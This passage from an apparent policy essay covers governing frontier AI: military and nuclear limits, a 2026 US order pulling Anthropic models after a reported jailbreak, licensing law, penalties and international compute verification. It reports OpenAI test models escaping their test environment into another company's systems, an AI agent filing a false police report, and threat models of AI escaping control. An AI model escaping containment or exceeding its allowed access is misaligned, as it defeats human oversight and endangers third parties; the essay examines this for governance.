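None of these is a treaty. Section 1638 is part of a law, but AGORA, a database of AI legislation, gives its title as a "Sense of Congress", a type of provision that normally creates no enforceable duty. A Senate bill would go further by prohibiting the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*.

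The newest agreement is broader than the earlier promises, but its content is uncertain. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), so an officer who approves a computer's plan in 20 seconds could count as "involved".

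An earlier step could do more to stop an accident from becoming a war. In September the two countries agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In Payne's games, a country that attacked by accident had no reliable way to convince its enemy that it hadn't meant to. A working hotline would give it a chance to explain, though the enemy might not believe it.

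### Easy to accept, hard to check

Governments find the narrow nuclear ban easy to accept because they give up little under it. No president wants a computer to start a nuclear war without permission, and armies can obey the ban while keeping their drones and targeting software. A general ban on military AI would take away tools that armies already use and that they fear their enemies would keep.

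The narrow ban is harder to check because it concerns a few programs inside a country's most secret systems. Investigators can examine a captured drone to see how it chooses targets, but inspecting nuclear command software could show a rival how to disable it, so no nuclear power is likely to allow such inspections. Engineers could also change the software after the inspectors left. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) acknowledges that such limits are hard to verify and recommends managing the risk partly through limits that countries impose on themselves.

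Keeping AI out of nuclear command can work for the launch decision, because each government has its own reasons to leave that decision to humans. It works less well for early warning, where AI offers advantages and the line between acceptable and unacceptable uses is vague. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) explains that the nuclear powers don't share a definition of "human control". Russia opposes putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law doesn't define it.

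The Arms Control Association proposes that the nuclear powers also discuss automated "firebreaks", which would block AI actions that lead to nuclear escalation. A firebreak could be fail-safe if it blocked every order that lacked human authorisation. But it would not stop a person from authorising a launch because of a false warning.

### Could AI make nuclear war less likely?

AI might have recognised the reflections that caused the Soviet satellites' false alarm. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, writes that AI could improve how warning systems process and verify information. A ban on all AI in early warning could therefore cause the kind of accident it was meant to prevent.

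But a better warning system can also make people too trusting. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, and a warning system detects every attack but also gives a false alarm once every 10,000 days (about 27 years). Only about 1% of its alarms would be real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, about 9% would be real, so an officer should still doubt each one. But a false alarm would come only once in about 270 years, so few officers would ever have seen the system be wrong. If that made them ten times as likely to believe a false alarm, they would believe as many false alarms as before.

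The best compromise is probably to let AI check warnings but not replace independent sensors or the people who compare them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* similarly argues that better detection could strengthen deterrence, but only if governments manage hazards such as automation bias and software flaws.

Another objection is that restraint by one side invites attack. GPT-5.2's losses in Payne's games seem to support this, but the rules favoured escalation. The objection is stronger for drones, since an army without autonomous weapons might lose to one that has them. It is weak for nuclear launch decisions if a country has submarines that can survive a first strike, because its leaders can take time to decide and still retaliate.

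A country that fears losing its leaders and weapons in the first minutes of a nuclear war has more reason to automate retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could send launch orders if an attack destroyed the leadership, though by most accounts it kept officers in the process. A government with a smaller and more vulnerable arsenal might be tempted to remove the officers. Making its weapons harder to destroy would reduce that temptation but make its rivals less secure.

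The most serious objection is that an AI system could escape human control in a company's data centre and use civilian laboratories or chemical plants to kill people, so even a complete ban on military AI would not stop it. Keeping AI out of weapons would deny an escaped system some ready-made means of killing, but a very capable system might break into military networks anyway.

### A ban on military superintelligence

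A ban on armed forces developing superintelligence would reduce this danger more than a ban on drones would, because it would stop some of the projects that could produce an uncontrollable system. A military project may also be more dangerous than a company's, because secrecy would keep outside experts from noticing mistakes and commanders would want to connect the system to weapons and intelligence networks. Fear of a rival would give them a reason to do so before anyone had shown it was safe.

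Suppose that five companies and two armed forces are trying to build superintelligence, and that each project has an independent 5% chance of losing control of it. The chance that at least one loses control is 30%. Banning only the military projects would reduce this to 23%. Banning only the companies' projects would reduce it to 10%, but only if the armed forces didn't hire the companies' researchers and take over their computers. These numbers are invented, but they show why a law against superintelligence should cover both kinds of project.

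Congress has told the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials to forecast AI development and plan for artificial general intelligence, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. A sensible ban on building it would still allow this planning, because governments need to understand what their rivals might build, even if they promise not to build it themselves.

Governments will accept this ban only if they believe that a superintelligence would be as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy. If nobody can control it, winning the race to build it brings no military advantage, and a government has a selfish reason to stop. But a government that expects its own scientists to solve the control problem might see a chance to dominate every rival, which would give it a much stronger motive to cheat than it would have to secretly automate a nuclear launch.

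## Enforcing the rules within one country

Getting companies to comply should be easier than getting states to comply, because a government can send inspectors into a company, fine it and imprison its managers.

Frontier developers are easy to find because there are only a handful of them and they depend on huge data centres and scarce specialised chips. An AI regulator could station staff at every company it supervises, which a tax office could not do with millions of businesses to track.

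Regulators will find it hard to know what AI developers are doing. A data centre looks the same from outside whether it is running a model for customers or training a forbidden one. Most of the people who could tell the difference work for the developers, which pay far more than governments do. Developers can also afford years of litigation. And anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the regulator knowing about them.

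### The order of 12 June 2026

The American government has in effect withdrawn permission for a frontier model once. In June 2026, Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a smaller group. Another company then told the government it had found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

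On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) noted that this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The Commerce Department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June.

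The two sides still disagree about whether the danger was real. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes former White House adviser David Sacks as saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. The letter gave no details of the government's concern.

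American policy was fail-open until the letter arrived. Afterwards, these two models were off by default and would have stayed off if officials were slow to act. The government could change the default in an evening because Anthropic kept the weights on machines it controlled, had a large business to lose and chose to obey. If the company had published the weights, the letter would not have stopped other people from running copies.

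The order was also narrow. It restricted who could use two finished models, so Anthropic's American staff could keep using them and train their successors. Even so, it lasted only 18 days. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. A rule that kept every leading company waiting for months would create much more pressure to end it quickly.

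### What the senators wanted to know

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 4 August that they supported action against dangerous models but objected to restrictions that officials made up case by case (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They asked what standard a model has to fail to be restricted, and how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a fixable flaw or an unacceptable capability. The distinction matters because Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak is enough to recall a model, hardly anyone could release a new one.

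The senators also asked whether a company gets notice, a chance to present technical evidence, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, had told Congress in July that other departments did not review the June letter. He explained that this kind of letter doesn't need their formal approval, whereas the departments of State, Defense and Energy do review applications for export licences (S&P Global, 2026). The bureau could therefore stop a model more easily than it could license one. A fail-safe rule should work this way, but it also makes it easy to punish a company the administration dislikes, and the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic.

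The senators also worried that customers who can't predict when an American model will become unavailable will switch to Chinese ones. They noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June order, but that reflects what investors expected and is weak evidence that customers switched. They also cited a company that used a Chinese model to investigate a break-in, but it did so because an American model's safeguards hindered the investigation. The worry is still serious for safety as well as trade, because a customer who downloads a Chinese open-weight model can keep running it whatever the Commerce Department orders.

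### Danger before release

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested internally left their test environment and entered another company's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model the company had never intended to release. A rule requiring a licence before release would therefore not have applied to it, however strict the regulator.

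A training licence would have applied, but the regulator would have had to decide before anyone could test the model. Reviews during training might have helped, because OpenAI later found that some of the same kinds of misbehaviour had become more common over a training run that contributed to the model. A licence for internal use fits best, but it would also have to cover testing, because a regulator can't demand test results and also forbid anyone to run the model. Biology laboratories handle a similar problem by matching containment to the organism. An AI licence could likewise specify what a model under test may connect to, who must monitor it and when testing must stop.

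Even that licence would depend on the company noticing a breach. One OpenAI team saw warning signs in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand what those signs meant. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after the other company had publicly reported an attack, and OpenAI disclosed its own part on 21 July. The FRONTIER Act's duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours would not have helped during the weeks when OpenAI's leaders didn't know they had anything to report. A government inspector on site might have connected these observations, or might also have missed their significance.

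### Whether existing law is enough

The Commerce Department based the June order on export law, which was a poor fit. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that one of the rules the department cited concerns military intelligence users from particular countries, such as Russia and China, while the order covered foreigners of every nationality. It is also doubtful that someone who types a question into a model and reads the answer has received an export, since the user never sees the weights and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible, but he noted that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that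 many members thought the law didn't already cover it.

LawAI, a research institute, surveyed the laws a president could use to license AI hardware, development and release, and concluded that they are not enough for a complete system. Export rules generally exempt published software, so they are weakest against open-weight models. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct industry for national defence, but presidents have mostly used it to get goods made. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that using it to keep models off the market would invite a lawsuit. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has also required agencies to have clear permission from Congress before deciding questions of great economic or political importance. Licensing frontier AI is such a question, so a durable approval rule needs a new statute.

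After Congress passes a statute, the agency still has to write the detailed rules. Mark and Scher describe the usual steps: a White House review of the draft (up to 90 days), public comment (30 to 60 days, or as many as 180 for complex rules) and another White House review (up to 90 days). With 60 days of comment, that can take

90 + 60 + 90 = 240 days,

not counting the time to write the rule or answer the comments. If training efficiency improves between 2.5-fold and 10-fold a year, the compute needed to reach a given capability would fall by a factor of about 1.8 to 4.5 while the agency waited. Congress can exempt an agency from most of these steps. It can also make the delay safe by forbidding the activity in the statute itself and leaving the agency to write the rules for permitting it, as the Sanders–Casar bill would.

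### Free speech

The US First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and courts have sometimes applied it to software. In the 1990s a federal court sided with Daniel Bernstein, who objected to needing a licence to publish an encryption program he had written as academic work. Mark and Scher think the algorithms used to train a model are probably protected too, because engineers read and discuss them, but that the weights probably aren't, because they are machine instructions and no person can read them as an argument. The Supreme Court has not ruled on either question.

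If courts treated the release of a model as speech, a licensing law might need four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify each refusal. A fail-safe rule conflicts with two of these, because it lets an application wait indefinitely and requires the developer to prove that its model is safe. Congress could reduce the conflict by setting deadlines and letting a company ask a judge to force a decision, while still barring release in the meantime. But a judge who placed the burden of proof on the government might order the release of a model that nobody could show to be either safe or dangerous.

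Mark and Scher argue that a licensing law could survive a free-speech challenge. Courts are more lenient when a law regulates what software does rather than the ideas it expresses, and they have upheld restrictions on code for 3D-printed guns. A licence that depended on whether a model can break into computers or resist being switched off would therefore have a good chance of being upheld. Rules about what a model may tell people would face a much stricter test. The government could probably meet it for instructions for making biological weapons, since the Supreme Court has accepted limits on speech that might help terrorists, but some judges may find loss of control too speculative to justify such rules.

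Restricting research would be harder still. To stop someone from publishing, the government generally has to prove that publication will cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a judge blocked a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. In that case, the government had decades of evidence about what hydrogen bombs do. A paper on a cheaper way to train models doesn't describe a weapon, and its danger depends on what somebody later builds. Approval rules for large training runs are therefore easier to defend in court than secrecy rules for the ideas behind them, even though those ideas gradually let developers do without large training runs.

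### Would the penalties deter anyone?

Under Hawley and Blumenthal's S.2938, a developer that releases a covered system without taking part in the government's testing programme would pay a fine of at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes this as enough to hurt even the largest companies. That seems wrong for a company with, say, $60 billion in annual revenue. It would take in about $164 million a day, so the minimum fine would be about 0.6% of that.

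The company's gain from cheating matters more than its total revenue. Suppose that skipping the tests lets it release a model 90 days earlier and earn an extra $2 billion. The minimum fine for those 90 days would be $90 million. To cancel the gain, the fine would have to be about $22 million a day if the government were certain to catch the company, and about $89 million a day if the chance of catching it were one in four. A court could impose more than the minimum, but a company can't be sure of that when it plans its budget.

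Managers can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders, so the Sanders–Casar bill's maximum of 20 years would probably deter most executives, and also the engineers whose help they need. It would work best against an open decision to build a forbidden system and less well against carelessness, since prosecutors in serious cases usually have to prove what the defendant knew or intended. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, discusses that summer's incidents and observes that a person who did what OpenAI's models did would have committed a felony. But no person did it, and nobody at OpenAI asked the models to. A law could deal with this by making it a crime to run a powerful model without the required containment, whether or not the model escapes.

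The bill's "corporate death penalty" would force a company to dissolve permanently, according to MeriTalk. The penalty is so severe that a government might not use it against a company whose models run government offices and hospitals. The developer's model weights would also still exist after it dissolved, and somebody would have to guard or destroy them.

These penalties work only if the company expects to be around to pay them. Some developers may believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will become too powerful to punish. Threats won't deter them, so the government would have to control their chips or stop the training run itself.

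### Inspectors, lobbyists and whistleblowers

Kessler's bureau has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. The bureau enforces export controls on everything from chips to aircraft parts, and it relies on another Commerce Department office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to assess models. More money would help, and LawAI points to a provision of the Defense Production Act that lets agencies hire experts outside the normal civil service at higher salaries. But a larger budget wouldn't guarantee more enforcement. By July the bureau had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, its longest gap since 2008.

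A regulator with enough staff may still come to serve the industry it supervises, which economists call regulatory capture. Its experts often come from the companies and hope to return, and it depends on the companies for information. Sacks cited this danger in arguing against licensing, and Axios credits him with keeping licensing out of the June executive order. His concern is reasonable, since the biggest developers would have the most influence over a licensing agency. But they have at least as much influence over a voluntary scheme, because they can leave it. Congress could reduce the danger by paying the agency's staff well, barring them from joining a developer for several years after they leave, and giving the agency no duty to promote the industry.

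State governments offer some protection if a federal regulator becomes too friendly with developers. California and New York passed frontier safety laws in 2025, and in 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside safety auditors. After the OpenAI incident, the legislators behind these laws proposed that the companies agree to slow down until safety research catches up, with independent checks that they are keeping the agreement (Sen. Scott Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*). The states would lose this role if Congress overrode their laws, as the Senate draft reported in September would have done.

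Employees may be the best source of information about a secret project. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, so they do little for someone who reports a dangerous but lawful training run. Requiring approval for such runs would help, because unapproved runs would then be illegal. Congress could also authorize payments for information, as it has in securities cases, where a whistleblower can receive 10–30% of what the government collects.

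If 200 people know about a forbidden project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If only 20 people know, it falls to 18%. A company would choose its most loyal staff for such a project, so the real chances may be lower. AI also makes a report less likely, because a company whose AI agents do most of the research needs fewer people to know about the project.

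### A lawsuit to stop development

Private groups have meanwhile asked a court to impose limits on AI companies that Congress has not. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco under California's unfair competition law. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that they want a judge to bar the companies from developing or releasing more capable systems, and from letting AI research such systems on its own.

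Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also lists incidents that involved no deliberate human attack, such as a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police.

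These quotations make it hard for the companies to call the danger imaginary, but they don't establish that selling AI is an unfair business practice. Private plaintiffs under this law also have to show that they have lost money or property, a requirement poorly suited to a case about human extinction. If they won, a judge would have to define "more capable" and enforce that definition without an agency's staff, and the order would bind only the companies in the case. The lawsuit is fail-open too, but it could be useful if it forced the companies to hand over unpublished internal documents about risks.

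### The comparison with nuclear power and aviation

Supporters of licensing can answer much of this by pointing to regulators that already work. Nuclear and aviation regulators also supervise rich companies that know more than they do, and struggle to hire experts and resist lobbying. Yet American nuclear plants need permission before they are built and again before they operate, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at the plants. Congress created the commission in the 1970s, after deciding that one agency should not both promote nuclear power and regulate it. The Commerce Department, which issued the June order, still both promotes and regulates AI.

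Aviation's record is more mixed than the count of two deaths in *Certified Safe* suggests, because that count covers only American commercial aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, Boeing changed the design, and Congress tightened the certification rules.

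The comparison is good evidence that a government can make powerful companies wait for permission and can enforce that requirement for decades. It supports the claim that most AI companies would comply most of the time. But aviation became safe largely by learning from crashes. Mark and Scher note that the Federal Aviation Administration exists because of a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Also, an uncertified AI model can be copied onto a hard drive, unlike an uncertified aircraft. A regulator as good as the aviation authorities would probably prevent many AI disasters. But if one uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, the regulator would have to do better than aviation authorities ever have, without being able to learn from a first disaster.

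## Enforcing the rules between countries

The argument's fourth premise is that states and their armed forces comply. If only one country stops, the danger moves to another. In MIRI's 2025 draft treaty, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too, a developer elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years. No police force can make a great power comply, so each government has to conclude that it is better off keeping the agreement than cheating.

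### When a state would comply

A state has reason to comply if

p × S + r × D > G

where:

- *p* is the chance that other states catch it cheating;
- *S* is what it loses if they do, for example through sanctions or because rivals restart their own projects;
- *r* is how much it thinks its cheating would raise the chance of a disaster such as extinction;
- *D* is how much it would lose in that disaster;
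- *G* is what it expects to gain by cheating, such as a military lead.

Suppose the gain is 100, the punishment 60, the chance of getting caught 50% and the loss in a disaster 10,000. Four governments that agree on these numbers but disagree about the danger would behave differently.

| Added risk of disaster (r) | Expected punishment (p × S) | Expected disaster loss (r × D) | Total | Complies? |
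|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 30 | 1 | 31 | No |
| 0.1% | 30 | 10 | 40 | No |
| 1% | 30 | 100 | 130 | Yes |
| 5% | 30 | 500 | 530 | Yes |

At the original odds of detection, a government would comply only if it put the added risk above 0.7%. A government that put the risk at 5% would comply even if it had no chance of being caught, but one that put it at 0.1% would cheat even if it were certain to be caught, because its total expected loss would be only 70. To deter that government at the original odds, other countries would have to raise the punishment from 60 to more than 180.

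The agreement can fail through distrust even if both governments fear superintelligence. If one expects the other to build it regardless, its own restraint prevents little, so *r* shrinks. For a government that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's, *r* could even be negative. The gain from cheating also grows, because a government that complies expects to fall behind. Inspections therefore have to assure governments willing to comply that their rivals are complying too, as well as deter cheating.

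### Checking that others comply

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three jobs: making sure new chips go only to monitored sites, finding existing chips outside those sites, and making sure the monitored chips aren't used to break the rules.

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, three firms make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. A treaty body could start by recording each chip as it is made and tracking it to a named data centre. Taiwan's disputed status complicates this, but Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already admits nuclear inspectors without being a party to the nuclear treaty.

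Tracing new chips would not account for the millions already sold, so each government would also have to register its existing clusters. Other governments could then compare the register with sales records. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has already used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, though its catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

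At a registered data centre, inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removes, adds or alters any. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves as highly feasible within two years.

Inspectors also need to know what the chips are computing. One way to check is to repeat part of the work. A company that says it spent March training a small medical model would hand over its code, its data and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. The inspectors would choose some intervals at random, rerun them on a machine they trust and check whether the weights match. If the run had 1,000 intervals and the company had falsified 10, rerunning 100 would catch at least one of them about 65% of the time. Power meters could help show whether the chips also did undeclared work.

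A cruder method is to connect the chips with slow cables. Training currently requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow cables can prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Better methods of training over slow connections would make this less effective. Chips could also monitor themselves, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms robust enough to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop.

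Intelligence agencies would look for unregistered clusters of AI chips. The standard unit for measuring a cluster is the H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building its size. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like a hospital's, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

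Those results assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state is trying to hide, others can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The state might put the chips in a mine with its own power supply. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that even the seabed could hold 100,000 chips, though this would be a much harder way to cheat than the alternatives.

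Finally, someone inside a secret project might report it. Scher and colleagues would require countries to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for foreign governments to notice if many of the best disappeared from public life.

| Method | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tracing chips | Sales records and national export controls, but no international tracking |
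| Registering clusters | Estimates by outside researchers, but no international register |
| Inspecting data centres | The companies' own cameras and guards, but no treaty inspectors |
| Checking computations | Research proposals and partial tools |
| Intelligence | Satellites, spies and public records, all in use |
| Whistleblowers | Legal protection in some places, but no international asylum scheme |

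*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification, so that one can catch what another misses. If six independent layers each missed a secret project half the time, all six would miss it only 1.6% of the time. But the proposed layers aren't fully independent, because a state that buried its cluster, generated its own electricity and housed the staff on site would weaken several of them at once.

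### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues set out the full text of a treaty that uses all these methods. It measures clusters in H100-equivalents and training in FLOP.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
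| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a registered, monitored facility |

The limit is strict. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would both ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale. The low limit leaves a margin in case training comes to need less computation. For the same reason, the treaty would ban research that greatly reduces the computation needed to train general-purpose models.

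An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would keep the register, coordinate inspections and adjust the limits. Much of the treaty is fail-safe. A training run couldn't start until both countries' inspectors approved it, and if inspectors couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. But one important provision is fail-open. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

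If one country suspects another, the treaty sets out a series of steps:

1. The accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.
2. The council can order an inspection of the suspected site, and the country has to admit inspectors within 24 hours.
3. If the council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions.
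4. As a last resort, other countries may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or destroy them by military force.

The consensus rule is a serious weakness in the second and third steps because it would let China and the United States each veto inspections on their own territory. The treaty would therefore be weaker against the two countries most likely to build superintelligence than against countries outside the council. Each of the two could still use its own spies and satellites to watch the other, and a veto would itself look suspicious, but the only remedies left would be pressure and force. The draft also suggests giving foreign inspectors less access to sensitive sites, which would include military data centres, where a secret project is perhaps most likely.

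A country could leave the treaty after giving a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters. No treaty can guarantee that a departing country would comply.

### What a secret cluster could train

The largest cluster anyone could keep off the register has 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The time it would need to reach the training limit is

time = limit ÷ (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

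where utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the training achieves. In a fast, low-precision mode, an H100 does about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. With 50% utilisation, the answer is

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years.

A 16-chip cluster would take about four years to reach the training limit in the slower, more precise mode that developers have often used. Few people would wait that long, so the 16-chip rule fits the limit well. But someone could buy a hundred such clusters for $50 million and, with perfect links between them, reach the limit in about a week. The treaty forbids linking clusters and restricts research on training across scattered sites, because either would defeat the rule.

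A government that hid a larger cluster could do much more computation. The next table uses the same assumptions and adds the time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the scale of the example model in the discussion of thresholds.

| Secret cluster | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 3.2 years | Poor |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 4 months | Good, unless a state hides it |
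| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | 12 days | Very good, but a state might still hide it |

A cluster too small for satellites to pick out could therefore break the limit in under two weeks. That wouldn't produce a superintelligence, since developers have trained much larger models without getting one. The limit is set so low mainly to provide this margin. The danger is a hidden cluster of 10,000 or more chips running for months. Intelligence agencies would have time to find it, but Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if the agencies failed, the system would monitor only the computers that states chose to show.

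### Biological weapons and nuclear safeguards

States have broken earlier bans on dangerous technologies. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards expanded its weapons programme behind a network of supposedly civilian laboratories called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Foreign governments suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the plant. Much of the best evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

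Negotiators spent years on a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the plan in 2001, arguing that inspections would fail to catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. Companies and armies could raise the same objections to inspections of data centres.

Nuclear safeguards have done better. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty is only part of the reason, because many countries relied on American protection instead of building their own bombs. But it made it harder to run a secret weapons programme, and inspectors could check South Africa's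 account when it gave up its six bombs.

The failures of nuclear safeguards have different causes. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. Iraq joined, but before 1991 it worked on a bomb at sites that inspectors didn't visit while they checked its declared material. Governments responded in 1997 with rules that gave inspectors more access to undeclared sites. In North Korea, inspectors noticed discrepancies in the country's account of its plutonium in 1992. Verification had worked, but the response didn't stop North Korea from refusing further access, leaving the treaty in 2003 and testing a bomb in 2006. In terms of the inequality, Iraq exploited a low chance of detection and North Korea was willing to accept the punishment.

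Even bitter rivals can agree to intrusive inspections. In 1987, while it was still running its secret biological weapons programme, the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with the United States. The treaty allowed each side to post inspectors outside one of the other's former missile plants for up to 13 years, where they could weigh and sometimes X-ray departing vehicles. Both sides destroyed the missiles it banned. The treaty collapsed in 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating.

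| | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a scarce ingredient to count? | No | Yes, enriched uranium or plutonium | Yes, advanced chips |
| How large is a secret site? | Possibly one laboratory | Usually a large plant | A large data centre, for now |
| Do permitted and forbidden work look alike? | Often | Partly | Often |
| Can a thief copy the product? | Yes, by growing it | No | Yes, in minutes or hours |

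Training a frontier model today resembles making a nuclear weapon, because it takes rare equipment and a great deal of electricity. A finished model is more like a pathogen, since anyone who steals a copy can make more. As training gets cheaper, it too will become more like work with pathogens, which is harder to monitor. This is a reason to start verification while chips are scarce and large training sites are easy to see.

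Nuclear and AI treaties also differ in how much failure humanity could survive, and better inspections can't change that. Four countries acquired nuclear weapons outside the nuclear treaty, and humanity survived. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone, an AI treaty would have to prevent even one from being built.

### Threatening sabotage

States might deter one another without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country makes a bid for superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They could start by spying, move on to cyberattacks that quietly spoil training runs, and eventually attack power supplies or bomb data centres. Because each country knows this, none should expect its bid to work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and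 Wang think something like this situation already exists. To make it more stable, they recommend that countries build data centres away from cities and explain in advance how they would escalate.

This kind of deterrence mostly reduces the gain from cheating. If the government that cheated because it put the added risk of disaster at 0.1% now expects an 80% chance that rivals will wreck its project, its expected gain falls from 100 to 20. The disaster risk it would cause also falls, from 10 to 2, but the total weighing against cheating is still 32, which exceeds the gain. The government therefore complies, even though it is no more convinced that superintelligence is dangerous.

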